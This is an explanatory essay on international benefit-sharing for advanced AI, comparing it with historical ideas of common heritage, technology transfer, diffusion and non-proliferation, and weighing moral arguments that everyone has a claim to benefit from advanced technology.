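# Benefit-sharing for advanced AI and its relation to technology transfer

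## What does benefit-sharing mean for advanced AI?

In AI, benefit-sharing means deliberate effort to extend the gains from the technology to people and countries that would otherwise get less of them. Diplomats had long applied the idea to genetic resources and outer space. AI companies took it up early, and OpenAI's 2018 charter lists "broadly distributed benefits" as its first principle. UN bodies and the American and Chinese governments have since called for some version of benefit-sharing, though they often mean quite different things by it. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) tries to classify these calls. Its scheme is easier to follow with some knowledge of how companies make and sell AI.

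The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages in which companies build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the moment. Staff first collect and clean a vast amount of text, images and other data. They run it through a neural network, a program made of many simple connected units, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections when the network makes mistakes. This pre-training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. It produces the weights, a very large set of numbers that record the strength of each connection. Engineers and human raters then refine the model for particular kinds of work, which takes less computing power (usually called compute) but a lot of labour. Finally, the company adds an interface and filters against harmful use. It may keep the weights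 on its own servers and sell access through an app or an API (a channel by which other companies' software sends requests to the model), or it may publish the weights for anyone to download and run, which makes the model open-weight. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Few poor countries could afford to build a frontier model, but they could still receive something from each stage of the process: chips, data and skills from the early stages, use of the finished product from the later ones, and some of the revenue at the end.

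### Three things to share, and three reasons to share them

Dennis and colleagues define international AI benefit-sharing as "efforts to support and accelerate international access" to AI's economic and broader societal benefits. The word "efforts" excludes benefits that markets would spread unaided, a distinction Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) also draw in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*. Because the definition is limited to international access, it also excludes what a rich country does for its own citizens.

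The definition covers sales promotions as well as gifts, as long as people in other countries get access sooner than they otherwise would. Dennis and colleagues count export finance as one possible form, citing the US Export-Import Bank, which authorised nearly $8 million between January 2020 and September 2023 to help poorer countries buy American AI technology. The definition therefore helps classify proposals but is not much use for judging them. Wiaterek and Snoeij question the term "benefit-sharing" because "sharing" may disguise dependency and "benefits" leaves out the extraction that produced the profits. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) set a stricter standard in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*. They argue that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, and that a mere opportunity to benefit is not enough. A discounted chatbot would not meet this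 standard in a village without electricity.

Benefits can be shared at each stage of AI production, starting with the resources for development: compute, technical talent, data, and information about how to train models. Governments could pool chips and grant time on them, much as European states pooled money for particle physics at CERN, or they could pay the cloud bills of developers in poor countries. Each resource loses much of its value without the others. A developer who knows how to train a model cannot do so without chips, and chips are of little use to a country whose engineers have moved abroad.

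Benefit-sharing can also mean widening access to finished systems. Companies could charge less in poorer countries, governments could subsidise use, and developers could release open-weight models. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, and Dennis and colleagues calculate that a year's subscription came to at least a fifth of average annual income in low-income countries. They also point out that the cost of running models was falling fast, so the affordability gap may narrow without intervention. Poor internet access will take longer to fix. About a third of the world's people lack reliable internet access, and in sub-Saharan Africa only 37 per cent were online in 2023.

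Finally, benefits can be shared as money. AI companies could give away part of their profits, and "The Windfall Clause" proposes that they commit to this in advance. Governments could tax AI earnings to increase their aid budgets, or a public fund could buy shares in AI companies and pay the dividends abroad. Recipients can spend money on AI or anything else, so they may prefer it to in-kind benefits of equal value.

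Dennis and colleagues find three motives behind calls for benefit-sharing. Some advocates want inclusive growth, meaning faster development in low- and middle-income countries and some protection for workers whom AI displaces. Others want technological self-determination, a country's ability to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own values and needs without undue outside control. Frontier states, which host the leading developers, have geopolitical aims. They may want allies, markets for their companies, or other countries' agreement to safety rules. In their summary of *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Clare, Manning and Dennis stress that the same form of sharing looks better or worse depending on the motive.

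| Form of sharing | Inclusive growth | Self-determination | Geopolitical aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development resources | Helps local firms, but slowly, and only alongside skills and infrastructure | Strongest fit: the country can build or adapt systems | Can win partners; can also equip competitors |
| Access to systems | Quick gains for people already online | Weak fit while the provider keeps the weights | Strong fit: wins users and leaves the provider leverage |
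| Financial proceeds | Strong fit: money can go to the most urgent need | Weak fit unless the country spends it on its own AI capacity | Can serve as payment for cooperation |

The motives also conflict. A frontier state that wants influence has reason to offer benefits it can take back, while a recipient that wants self-determination has reason to prefer benefits it can keep. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that the dependence feared by advocates of self-determination may be part of what attracts a state with strategic goals to benefit-sharing.

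### Technology transfer as a part of benefit-sharing

Technology transfer means passing on equipment, rights and know-how so that the recipient can make, run or adapt a technology itself. Dennis and colleagues mention it only briefly, as one way to build up local industries with shared resources, and treat the spread of dangerous capabilities as a risk that any scheme has to manage. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) makes technology transfer and preventing that spread part of benefit-sharing itself. It defines benefit-sharing as the fair distribution of AI's gains and opportunities, and access to them, "under conditions of safety". Its three pillars are redistribution of economic gains, technology transfer with capacity-building, and non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities (keeping them from reaching more states or groups).

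Whether technology transfer is a separate idea or a pillar of benefit-sharing affects how one would judge a real policy. Imagine a government that gives generous cash grants to a group of poor countries but forbids the export of advanced chips to them. If transfer is a separate idea, the government has shared benefits and declined to transfer technology, and a critic has to argue for transfer on its own merits. If transfer is a pillar, the government has only partly shared benefits, and the critic can object to the export ban on that basis. But non-proliferation is also a pillar under this definition, so the government can present the same ban as a contribution to benefit-sharing. Grouping the three aims under one name does not resolve the conflict between them, and it lets both sides appeal to benefit-sharing.

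A shorter companion piece, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025), proposed mechanisms for the summit that India hosted in February 2026. ("Global Majority" covers roughly the countries that others call the Global South.) They included a public stock of models, datasets and APIs, patent pools like those that widened access to medicines, and coalitions for training. The piece also urged signatories to commit to open-weight models, with safety standards from the start. Yet nobody can recall an open-weight model after release, and users can remove its safeguards with further training, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary*. This hardly matters for a small model that translates Hausa, but if a model could help someone make a weapon, technology transfer would call for releasing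 the weights and non-proliferation for withholding them.

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) uses "technology transfer" even more loosely. It places the term beside capacity-building and development finance, and lists controlled flows of compute, algorithms, data and applications under it. A rented application might count as transferred technology on that reading, but not on the narrower one, since the renter has not learned how to make, run or alter the underlying model. The narrower reading is more useful because it distinguishes a country that uses AI from one that can produce it.

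### Benefits and power

A related distinction is between sharing benefits and sharing power. A state shares benefits when it gives something of value without much changing its position relative to the recipient. Aid money is the standard example, and monitored access to a model is another. A state shares power when the gift does change that position. Giving away the weights of a frontier model would do this, as would giving offensive military technology or a veto over whether a new model is deployed.

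The difference between benefits and power matters most in hard bargaining. A government that gives up its own frontier AI programme surrenders power, and it may reasonably refuse to accept benefits in return, because the other side could stop providing them once its lead was safe.

In practice, the line between sharing benefits and sharing power is hard to draw. If a grant of money is large and irrevocable enough, it starts to look like power, because the recipient can use it to buy laboratories and allies. A host gives up little by inviting a partner to an ethics working group but a great deal by giving it a vote on deployment, and many arrangements would fall in between. A benefit can also turn into power over time. A training programme for engineers doesn't change the balance of power this year, but it might in fifteen years. Access to the same model can be either a benefit or something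 closer to power, depending on its form. A foreign ministry that queries the model through a monitored API has a benefit its supplier can cut off, while a ministry that holds the weights has something closer to power.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh write that the moral claim to benefit materially from a technology is distinct from a right to a say in how it is governed, though they think people likely have both. Dennis and colleagues suggest that "sharing governance" could itself be a further form of benefit-sharing. Whether the term includes governance matters to negotiators. Wiaterek and Snoeij report that Global Majority countries stress sovereignty and control over AI for their own development, so a frontier state that offered them cheap subscriptions would not meet their request for control.

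### One country, four offers

Suppose a frontier state offers a low-income country of 20 million people help worth $60 million a year. The country could not build its own frontier model with this help, since the compute alone for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, cost an estimated $78 million. It can choose among cash, cheap model access, a data centre, and training for its own model builders.

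Shared as cash, the benefit comes to $3 per person. The government could give the money to citizens or spend it on clinics, power lines or fibre-optic cable, and it need not buy any AI. If the donor stops paying, the country keeps what it has built but loses the next year's income. Its ability to build or run AI is limited to what it chose to buy. Cash also raises the question of who controls it within the country, since payments through a ministry invite political interference, and payments directly to citizens let an outsider decide how the country's resources are distributed.

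The same $60 million would buy 250,000 subscriptions at the January 2025 price of ChatGPT Plus, or a very large volume of API use. Of the four offers, this one would show results fastest. Within months, wherever there is power and a connection, nurses could draft notes with a frontier model and local firms could sell applications built on it. Under this arrangement, called structured access, the provider can watch for misuse and limit what users do. It can also switch the service off. T7's *Reducing global imbalances in AI* (2026), a paper from the think-tank group that advises the G7, calls access to AI "fragile and reversible" for this reason. In January 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each excluded a list of countries from their services, including Iran, Russia and Syria. After a withdrawal, our country would have its own data, some software that no longer worked, and staff who knew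 how to use a model. It could move to another supplier if one would accept it. If the offer had been an open-weight model, the country could still run its downloaded copy on whatever chips it could find, though the copy would slowly fall behind newer models.

With a data centre on its own soil, the country can keep sensitive records at home, run open-weight models, and rent spare capacity to its neighbours. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) observes that countries which host AI chips have jurisdiction over them, while others must rent, and counts the power to set tax rates among the advantages of hosting. If the giver withdraws, what the country keeps depends on the contract. If the country owns the chips, it keeps working machines, though they age and need spare parts from abroad. If a foreign company owns and operates them, the country may keep only a building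 and an electricity connection. A contract might also require the country to buy cloud services only from the giver, which Dennis and colleagues warn could hinder the independence the centre was meant to support.

Training people is the slowest form of benefit-sharing, and it may produce almost no results in the first year. Later, the graduates can adapt open-weight models to local languages, advise the health ministry on which products to refuse, and write rules for foreign AI systems with some understanding of how those systems work. Nigeria's N-ATLAS, an open-source language model for several languages, is the kind of project such people take on. The giver can't take the knowledge back, but the country can lose it if the graduates leave. Reportedly, only one in five AI researchers trained in India was still there in 2022. Unless graduates have good jobs and some compute at home, they may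 end up working for the giver's own companies.

Only the training and a data centre that the country owns and can run amount to technology transfer in the narrow sense. They are also the least useful offers on their own, because a data centre needs trained engineers to run it, and they need its machines to apply their training. A government worried about withdrawal might therefore split the $60 million between training, a modest number of chips it owns outright, and salaries that keep its engineers in the country. With a downloaded open-weight model, it could keep running its own AI services after the last payment, at roughly the capability it had reached by then.

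## How do benefit-sharing, technology transfer, diffusion and non-proliferation differ?

The advice to split the $60 million assumes that the country should end up able to run AI for itself. Someone who cared mainly about use would spend most of the money on subscriptions, and an export-control official would want to know what the trained engineers planned to build. These positions draw on older bodies of thought. Ideas about benefit-sharing developed around seabed minerals, technology transfer around factory licences, diffusion around seed corn, and non-proliferation around uranium. People in AI policy have borrowed all four vocabularies, often without noticing the commitments that came with them.

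### Benefit-sharing and the ocean floor

In August 1967, the Permanent Mission of Malta to the United Nations asked the General Assembly to discuss the seabed beyond national waters, in its *Request for the Inclusion of a Supplementary Item in the Agenda*. Malta feared that technologically advanced countries would soon be able to mine this area and divide it among themselves. It proposed that states declare the seabed "a common heritage of mankind", which no state could appropriate, and use the net financial benefits from it mainly to develop poor countries. An international agency would control the area as a trustee for all countries.

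Arvid Pardo, the Maltese ambassador, made the case that November in a speech to the United Nations General Assembly's *First Committee, 1515th Meeting* (1967). He said that potato-shaped lumps of ore called manganese nodules covered about a fifth of the Pacific floor. By one estimate he cited, they held enough copper for 6,000 years at 1960 rates of consumption, compared with 40 years in known reserves on land. He said international law encouraged anyone with the technical competence to take this ore. He predicted a scramble larger than the colonial one for Asia and Africa, in which "the strong would get stronger, the rich richer". He also saw that countries could lose even if nobody took anything from them, because unrestricted mining would hold down the price of the minerals they exported. A country whose economy depends on call centres could similarly object that AI would hold down the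 price of the services it exports.

Pardo quoted the phrase from a resolution of that July, in which a conference of lawyers and judges had called the high seas "the common heritage of all mankind". Gabriel and Kasirzadeh recount that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights had also included a right to share in the benefits of science in 1948. Malta added a definite source of money and an agency to oversee it. Under its argument, a poor country did not have to earn its share.

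Countries that supplied plants, seeds and microbes to foreign laboratories later argued for a share of the benefits because the resources were theirs, whereas the argument for sharing the benefits of the seabed is that nobody owns it. In 1983 members of the UN Food and Agriculture Organization agreed to treat plant genetic resources as a heritage of mankind that should be available without restriction. For countries rich in species, this meant that foreign companies could collect samples for free and sell patented products back to them. These countries pressed for sovereignty over their resources, which the Convention on Biological Diversity recognised in 1992, and for a share of the gains in return for access.

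Advocates of AI benefit-sharing have to choose between these arguments. *The Principle of Shared Utilization of Benefits* (2025) uses the genetic one, because communities in the Global South provide data and get no reward. A country's claim would then presumably grow with the data it had contributed, so a country whose people are mostly offline would have a weak claim. Pardo's argument would cover that country too, but it requires AI, or something that goes into AI, to be common property, which the companies that paid for the chips will dispute.

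### Technology transfer and the failed code of conduct

By the 1970s many former colonies wanted technology as well as a share of the proceeds. On 1 May 1974 the United Nations General Assembly adopted the *Declaration on the Establishment of a New International Economic Order*. Developing countries had 70 per cent of the world's people but 30 per cent of its income, which the assembly blamed on the remains of colonial rule and an economic system that dated from before most of these countries were independent. The declaration's principles included access to modern science and technology and "the creation of indigenous technology". An accompanying programme called for an international code of conduct on technology transfer.

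Governments negotiated the code in blocs at the UN Conference on Trade and Development (UNCTAD). The Group of 77 represented developing countries, Group B the rich market economies, and Group D the Soviet bloc. They disagreed early on about whether the code should be binding. Geoffrey Oldham, quoted by the STEPS Centre in *UNCTAD-III, Santiago*, recalled that the Group of 77 wanted a mandatory code and Group B a voluntary one, "if it was going to exist at all". The Pugwash movement, a network of scientists, wrote a draft to try to break the deadlock. A UN conference took up the negotiations in October 1978. Blair's outline of the text from that session, *United Nations International Code of Conduct on the Transfer of Technology*, still had a question mark after "legally binding".

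Negotiators agreed on a definition of technology transfer in UNCTAD's *Draft International Code of Conduct on the Transfer of Technology* (1985). It covers passing on systematic knowledge for making a product, applying a process or providing a service, but not the "mere sale or mere lease of goods". If a textile firm imported looms, the purchase alone would not count, but teaching the firm's engineers to redesign the looms would.

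Under the draft, a supplier should charge a fair price and state it clearly enough for the buyer to compare it with others. It should explain the separate parts of a package so that the buyer can judge each one, and disclose any serious safety risks it knows of. If the buyer asks, the contract should provide for spare parts and for training local staff. Rich countries' governments should give developing countries the "freest and fullest possible access" to technology that is not in private hands, and should ease access to private technology as far as practicable.

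The draft code centred on a list of 14 restrictive practices that suppliers wrote into contracts. A supplier might claim without payment any improvement the buyer made, stop the buyer from doing its own research, or make it purchase parts it didn't want. Governments would have had to police these practices themselves, because the draft barred the code's international bodies from acting "like a tribunal" or passing judgement on a particular deal.

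Even so, the blocs could not agree on the list. Group B wanted to put the word "unreasonably" in front of many of the prohibitions. The underlying dispute was about how to recognise a bad contract, and UNCTAD's *Negotiations on an International Code of Conduct on the Transfer of Technology* (1995) describes it as a competition test against a development test. Suppose a licence forbids a small Kenyan pump maker to do research on the licensed design. The clause would pass a competition test if it didn't harm competition in the pump market, which it probably wouldn't with so small a firm, but it would fail a development test because it plainly keeps Kenya from learning to design pumps.

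The talks broke down on 1 June 1985. *Technology Code Negotiations Fail* (Raghavan, 1985) reported that the rich countries wanted to exempt dealings between a parent company and its own subsidiary. With that exemption, a multinational could have avoided the list by transferring technology only to firms it owned. Negotiators proposed a compromise that would have allowed the practices within a company as long as it obeyed the laws and declared development policies of the receiving country. According to sources in the Group of 77, the Netherlands, Britain and the United States refused the compromise.

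The code remained unresolved for another decade, until UNCTAD's secretary-general proposed formally suspending the negotiations in 1995. By then, many developing countries had relaxed their rules on technology contracts to attract foreign investment. The new trade agreement on intellectual property, known as TRIPS, had also adopted the competition test, and UNCTAD believed this had ended the debate. The Group of 77 had lost the argument about the purpose of technology contracts, and a code without a development test would have been little more than competition law.

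### Diffusion and hybrid corn

Nobody owes anybody anything in the early research on diffusion, which began as an effort to explain why farmers changed their seed. The economist Zvi Griliches, in *Hybrid Corn* (1957), compared how quickly different American states took up a new, higher-yielding kind of corn. He fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of each state's corn land under hybrid seed:

P(t) = K / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

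P is the share at time t, K is the ceiling at which adoption levels off, b is the speed of adoption, and a sets when adoption starts. Griliches traced most of the differences between states to profit. Breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each region, and seed companies began where they expected the best market. Farmers in Alabama therefore waited years longer than farmers in Iowa for a seed that suited their land. Once a suitable seed was on sale, farmers switched faster where they stood to gain more. In Iowa, hybrids went from 10 to 90 per cent of corn land in about four years.

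Everett Rogers, a rural sociologist, extended this kind of study to innovations of all kinds in *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962). He described how news of an innovation spreads through a community, and sorted people by how early they adopt, from "innovators" to "laggards". He later criticised his own field for a "pro-innovation bias", the assumption, evident in the word "laggard", that everyone ought to adopt.

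Seed saved from a hybrid corn crop yields poorly, so farmers had to buy new seed every year. Nearly every farmer in the Corn Belt came to use hybrid corn, and it probably raised their incomes, but almost none of them could produce the seed. Under UNCTAD's definition, no technology was transferred to these farmers, because they were only buying goods. A country where many people subscribe to AI services would be in much the same position.

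In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding treats diffusion as a question of national power. He argues that a country's rise depends more on how widely it spreads general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, through its economy than on dominating the newest industries, as is commonly thought. In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in chemicals, yet the United States became the leading economic power. Ding credits the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts across many American industries, helped by a large supply of ordinary mechanical engineers. On this account, a government should worry less about which country has the best AI model and more about how many of its own firms can use one. Ding's theory gives it no reason to help a foreign economy do the same, and may give it a reason not to if that economy is a rival.

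### Non-proliferation and export controls

In 1946 the US Congress barred officials from sharing atomic weapons secrets even with Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the bomb. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 made withholding nuclear weapons technology a general rule and promised help with peaceful nuclear energy in return. By then, Western governments had also restricted the sharing of ordinary industrial technology, without promising anything in return.

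The United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) in 1949 to keep militarily useful goods from the Soviet bloc. CoCom had no treaty, but its members kept common lists of weapons, nuclear items and "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. A member that wanted to sell a listed item to the Soviet Union needed the consent of all the others. The members owed this restraint only to each other, and the countries they refused to supply had no say in the decisions.

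In 1976, as the UNCTAD negotiations were getting under way, a Pentagon task force led by J. Fred Bucy of Texas Instruments published *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology*. The task force thought officials should concentrate on design and manufacturing knowledge, which mattered much more than most finished products. A Soviet buyer learned little from a machine alone but a great deal from a complete factory or a licence that included training. The Group of 77 had also concluded that such deals create new producers. It wanted more of them, on better terms, while the task force wanted to keep them from communist countries.

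The two policies conflicted in the draft code. One of three competing titles for the chapter on restrictive practices began "Exclusion of political discrimination", a natural demand for the Soviet bloc, since CoCom existed to discriminate against it. But the draft's principles also recognised state sovereignty, including "the requirements of foreign policy and national security", so a government could have accepted the code and kept its export control lists.

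CoCom closed in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, has looser rules and a wider membership that includes Russia. Members agree on control lists and inform each other about certain sales, but each decides for itself what to license, and no member can veto another's exports.

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, tend to use different terms. Zhang (2026), in *Two Visions of Global Governance in the Age of AI*, writes that the United States starts from security and offers managed access through trusted networks, while China starts from development and speaks of diffusion and capacity-building. Zhang adds that strategic interests underlie both positions. The terms are also not a reliable guide to policy. For example, the US government's "AI Diffusion" rule of January 2025 was mainly a set of export controls.

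### Where the commitments conflict

| Idea | Who owes what to whom | On what ground | What counts as success | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit-sharing | Those who exploit a resource owe part of the gains to everyone, or to those who supplied it | Common ownership, or a contribution | Recipients are better off | A trustee for all countries, or supplier and user by contract |
| Technology transfer | Owners of technology and their governments owe know-how on fair terms to developing countries | Colonial history and unequal bargaining power | The recipient can make and adapt the technology | The recipient's government, under agreed international standards |
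| Diffusion | Nobody owes anything abroad; a government may owe its own citizens good conditions for adoption | Profit, productivity and national power | Many people and firms use the technology | Buyers and sellers, with some help from governments |
| Non-proliferation | Holders of a dangerous capability owe each other restraint | Shared danger | The capability does not spread | The holders |

A policy can meet the standard in one row and fail the one in another. If a seabed agency paid every poor country its royalty on time, benefit-sharing would have succeeded, but none of those countries would be any closer to running a mining ship. Cash from AI profits would likewise bring them no closer to building or running advanced AI themselves.

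Technology transfer and non-proliferation conflict more directly, because a successful transfer creates a new producer. Export-control officials fear that this producer could sell to third countries without asking the original supplier, while the supplier fears being undercut. A company and its government may therefore both want to refuse a transfer, but for different reasons, and the country they refuse cannot easily tell whether the motive is security or commercial interest.

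### One proposal in four vocabularies

Suppose a company in a frontier state offers ten countries in one region an AI model that helps scientists design drugs. Hospitals and laboratories there may use it free for ten years. The company will run the model in a local data centre with its own staff and teach 300 scientists to work with it. It will also pay a regional health fund 2 per cent of its revenue from any drug they discover with the model. The company keeps the weights, and its filters block and log requests about dangerous pathogens.

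A negotiator focused on benefit-sharing first asks whether the 2 per cent is a gift or a payment for something. If the company trained the model on patient records from the region, the ten countries can argue that they supplied a raw material and should help set the price. If it did not, they need an argument closer to Pardo's, and 2 per cent may be the most they can get.

A veteran of the UNCTAD talks would pay little attention to the fund. The scientists will learn to use the model but not to build or alter one, so the offer is close to the "mere lease" that the draft code excluded. Several of the 14 practices may also apply. The veteran would ask whether the company will let local engineers take over the data centre once they are trained, whether they can adapt the model to local diseases, and who owns any improvements they make.

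An economist who studies diffusion would consider free use and 300 trained scientists excellent. The economist would track the share of laboratories using the model each year and try to explain why adoption levels off where it does. One reason might be that the rural hospitals have no reliable power. Ownership of the weights would matter to the economist only if it affected the number of users.

A non-proliferation official would approve of the sealed weights and the logs, and might ask for checks on the 300 scientists. The health fund would matter to this official only as something the company could threaten to withhold if anyone broke the rules.

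All four could sign the agreement as it stands, though the UNCTAD veteran would complain. In the fourth year, the scientists ask for the model's weights to retrain it on a local parasite. The benefit-sharing negotiator has no strong view, and neither does the economist, as long as people keep using the model. The UNCTAD veteran says this request is the point of the arrangement. The non-proliferation official says no, because anyone who can retrain the model can also remove its filters.

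### Can one scheme hold all four?

There is a good case for putting these aims in one framework, as Adan and colleagues do. Malta's original proposal combined promises of money for poor countries with reserving the seabed for peaceful purposes. A package can also produce agreements that separate negotiations would not, because the parties want different things. The company in the example cares more about its weights than about 2 per cent of its drug revenue, while some of the ten governments may care more about the revenue. Much of the AI that poor countries could use also carries little risk. For a model that reads chest X-rays, governments can pursue use, local skills and shared revenue together because there is no secret to protect. Dennis and colleagues recommend starting with low-risk measures, such as digital infrastructure, while governments discuss the harder ones.

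The case against joining the ideas rests on requests like the one in the fourth year. Read strictly, the safety condition in the definition Adan and colleagues use puts non-proliferation first whenever it conflicts with technology transfer. That may be the right priority for a model that could help someone design a pathogen, but somebody has to judge whether a given model is that dangerous. Malta would have given such decisions to a trustee for all countries, the Group of 77 wanted them made under the recipient's own law, and CoCom's members kept them for themselves. If a joint scheme doesn't say who decides, the company and its government will, because they hold the weights.

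Their refusal would also do little for safety if the region could get a similar model elsewhere. CoCom worked, as far as it did, because the main Western suppliers kept to one list. The United States and China have no common list for AI, so the ten governments could ask China for a model if the United States refused. Zhang notes that Chinese companies put more emphasis on open-weight models, and thinks that most developing countries would prefer to deal with both powers.

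A joint scheme is therefore workable, but only if its members settle the fourth-year question before they sign. They would need to agree on who judges the danger, ideally someone with no stake in drug sales, on what evidence, and what the ten countries receive if the answer is no. For example, the company might have to retrain the model on the parasite itself, under the local scientists' direction, and pay 4 per cent into the fund instead of 2. The ten countries would still be unable to build the model, but they would have known about that possibility when they agreed to the terms.

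## Does everyone have a moral claim to benefit from advanced AI?

When the ten countries ask the drug-design company for 4 per cent, they may be asking for a favour or for something the company owes them. If it is a favour, they should take what they can get, but if the company owes it, they can complain when the offer is too low, and outsiders have a reason to take their side. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Should Provide a Shared Benefit for as Many People as Possible* discusses a principle that AI researchers drew up at a conference in Asilomar, California, in 2017. Joshua Greene, a psychologist at Harvard, sums up the principle's message to whoever gets advanced AI first as "It's not yours." The philosopher Patrick Lin worries that the principle assumes consequentialism, the view that only the results of an action make it right or wrong, which could justify harming a few people badly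 if many others gained enough.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, who work at Google DeepMind, similarly claim that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technology. They give five arguments for this, starting from different moral views. They call a technology advanced if it changes many parts of life and could create enormous value, as electricity did. If AI turns out to be less important than that, their claim may not cover it. They do not ask for equal shares, and they accept that inventors and investors may deserve more than other people, but they reject a right to keep all the benefit.

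### Human rights and basic needs

The human-rights argument starts from a short list of rights, such as those to adequate food, health care, schooling and shelter. No modern society can secure these without technology, so people who lack them have a claim on the technology that would provide them. The claim is strongest when there is no alternative, as with a vaccine during an epidemic, and it can then override the owner's right to control the technology.

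Gabriel and Kasirzadeh concede that human rights do not yet depend on AI in most of its uses, so they loosen that condition and require only that a technology be the best feasible way to meet a need. Mobile phones helped poor people to trade, learn and get medical help without waiting for better governments or bigger aid budgets, and AI might do the same. But the argument then holds only where AI meets the need better than the feasible alternatives, and sometimes it may not. If a village has no clinic, a nurse may do more for the villagers' health than a chatbot, and their claim would then be to some of the money from AI rather than to the technology itself.

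It is also unclear who has to meet the claim, since human rights law puts the duty mainly on states. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that when a state fails its people, the duty passes to whoever is best able to help, which may be a rich country or an AI company.

The human rights argument weakens once people have what they need. A right to adequate food gives a hungry person a claim to food, but only until she has enough. Suppose everyone in a country has food, housing, schooling and decent health care, on a tenth of the income of a frontier state. If AI then doubles the frontier state's income and changes nothing in the poorer country, people there may feel this is unfair, but they cannot claim it violates their human rights. New technology can raise the standard of what counts as adequate, so cheap AI diagnosis might one day become part of the right to health. The claim would still stop at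 the new standard, which is why Gabriel and Kasirzadeh call it "capped". It is strong for the one person in ten who lives on less than $3 a day, and much weaker for a comfortable family in Brazil.

### Beneficence and birthplace

In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, invented forceps that could save mother and child in a difficult birth. They kept the instrument secret for more than three generations to protect their business. Other doctors adopted forceps only after a Flemish surgeon, Jan Palfijn, invented a similar pair and showed them in public in 1723. By contrast, when Volvo's engineer Nils Bohlin developed the three-point seat belt, the company let other carmakers use it from 1959 without paying royalties.

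Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think most people would accept the principle that if you can do something extraordinarily good with little sacrifice, you ought to do it. By this principle, the Chamberlens acted wrongly, and AI developers ought to share the benefits of AI widely because doing so could do enormous good. A consequentialist would agree, but so might many people who share Lin's worries. The principle covers any large benefit, so even people who already have enough would have a claim.

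The argument from beneficence faces a difficulty because advanced AI costs a great deal to build. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that the cost is small compared with the possible gain. This reply makes the principle much harder to accept, because few people believe they must spend a fortune whenever strangers would gain a larger one. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that some philosophers count the cost in absolute terms, and say the matter needs more work. The argument is stronger once a model exists, because the company has already paid for the training and serving one more user takes only some compute. Offering cheap access to people who could never have paid the full price therefore costs the company little.

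Another argument appeals to luck. A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times more likely to die before age five than one born in a high-income country. The child did nothing to cause this, and many people think it unfair for anyone to be worse off than others through no fault of their own. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh infer that people with better luck have a responsibility to make things fairer. Access to advanced technology strongly affects which countries prosper, so those who control AI should use it to even out people's chances. The argument does not depend on who caused the inequality, and it applies even where nobody is very poor.

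A critic may ask why the lucky should share AI when they could send money instead. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that not enough money is being given, so the duty passes to people who can help in other ways. They have less to say to someone who agrees that the lottery of birth is unfair but denies that anyone therefore has a duty to correct it; they write that defenders of the argument may "simply dig in and hold the line".

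### Knowledge and the world economy

The argument from luck would give a hermit with wealth to spare much the same duty as an AI company. Two other arguments depend on what AI companies have done.

Modern AI builds on centuries of other people's work, from the logic of Leibniz and Boole to taxpayer-funded research. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh call this stock of ideas the "global tree of knowledge". They treat science as a shared practice in which anyone who draws on the common stock should also add to it. AI companies draw on it heavily, so they ought to contribute in return, and publishing their research would normally count. But some AI research is too dangerous to publish, and publication may not be enough anyway, because science also depends on healthy, educated people. The companies should therefore share material benefits as well.

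The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick rejected debts of this kind in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). In his example, your neighbours set up a public-address system and take turns entertaining the street for a day. You have enjoyed listening from your window, but you never agreed to take part, so in Nozick's view you need not give up a day when your turn comes. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that AI companies, unlike the listener, actively collect public knowledge on an industrial scale and sell what they make from it. That difference is real, but it does not show that they must repay everyone. A farmer who doubles her harvest by studying free books on irrigation has also made active use of public knowledge, and few people would say she owes the world a share of the crop. If an AI company owes more than she does, the reason is probably the size of its gains, and the argument then depends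 on beneficence.

The remaining argument is about the world economy. Trade rules, treaties and sanctions shape people's lives everywhere, and hardly anyone can opt out of them. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that such a system must meet standards of justice, as a state's institutions must. It now fails to meet even modest ones. Hunger affects 650 million people, trade rules often protect industries in rich countries, and rulers who seize a poor country's natural resources can legally sell them abroad. AI companies profit from this system and have unusual power to offset its effects, so they should make sure that everyone benefits from what they build.

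One objection is that governments made the rules and should change them. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that rich states may have the main responsibility, but say that others have to step in while those states do not act. The argument also assumes that economic justice applies across borders, which some philosophers deny.

### What international law requires

Most governments have already accepted a version of the claim in law. Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights includes a right to share in the benefits of science. It also protects the material interests of people who produce scientific work, so its drafters evidently thought that inventors could profit while others benefited. The declaration is not a treaty, but Article 15 of the 1966 International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights made the right binding on states that ratified it. China has ratified the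 covenant. The United States, which has most of the leading AI companies, signed it in 1977 but never ratified it, so it is not bound by it.

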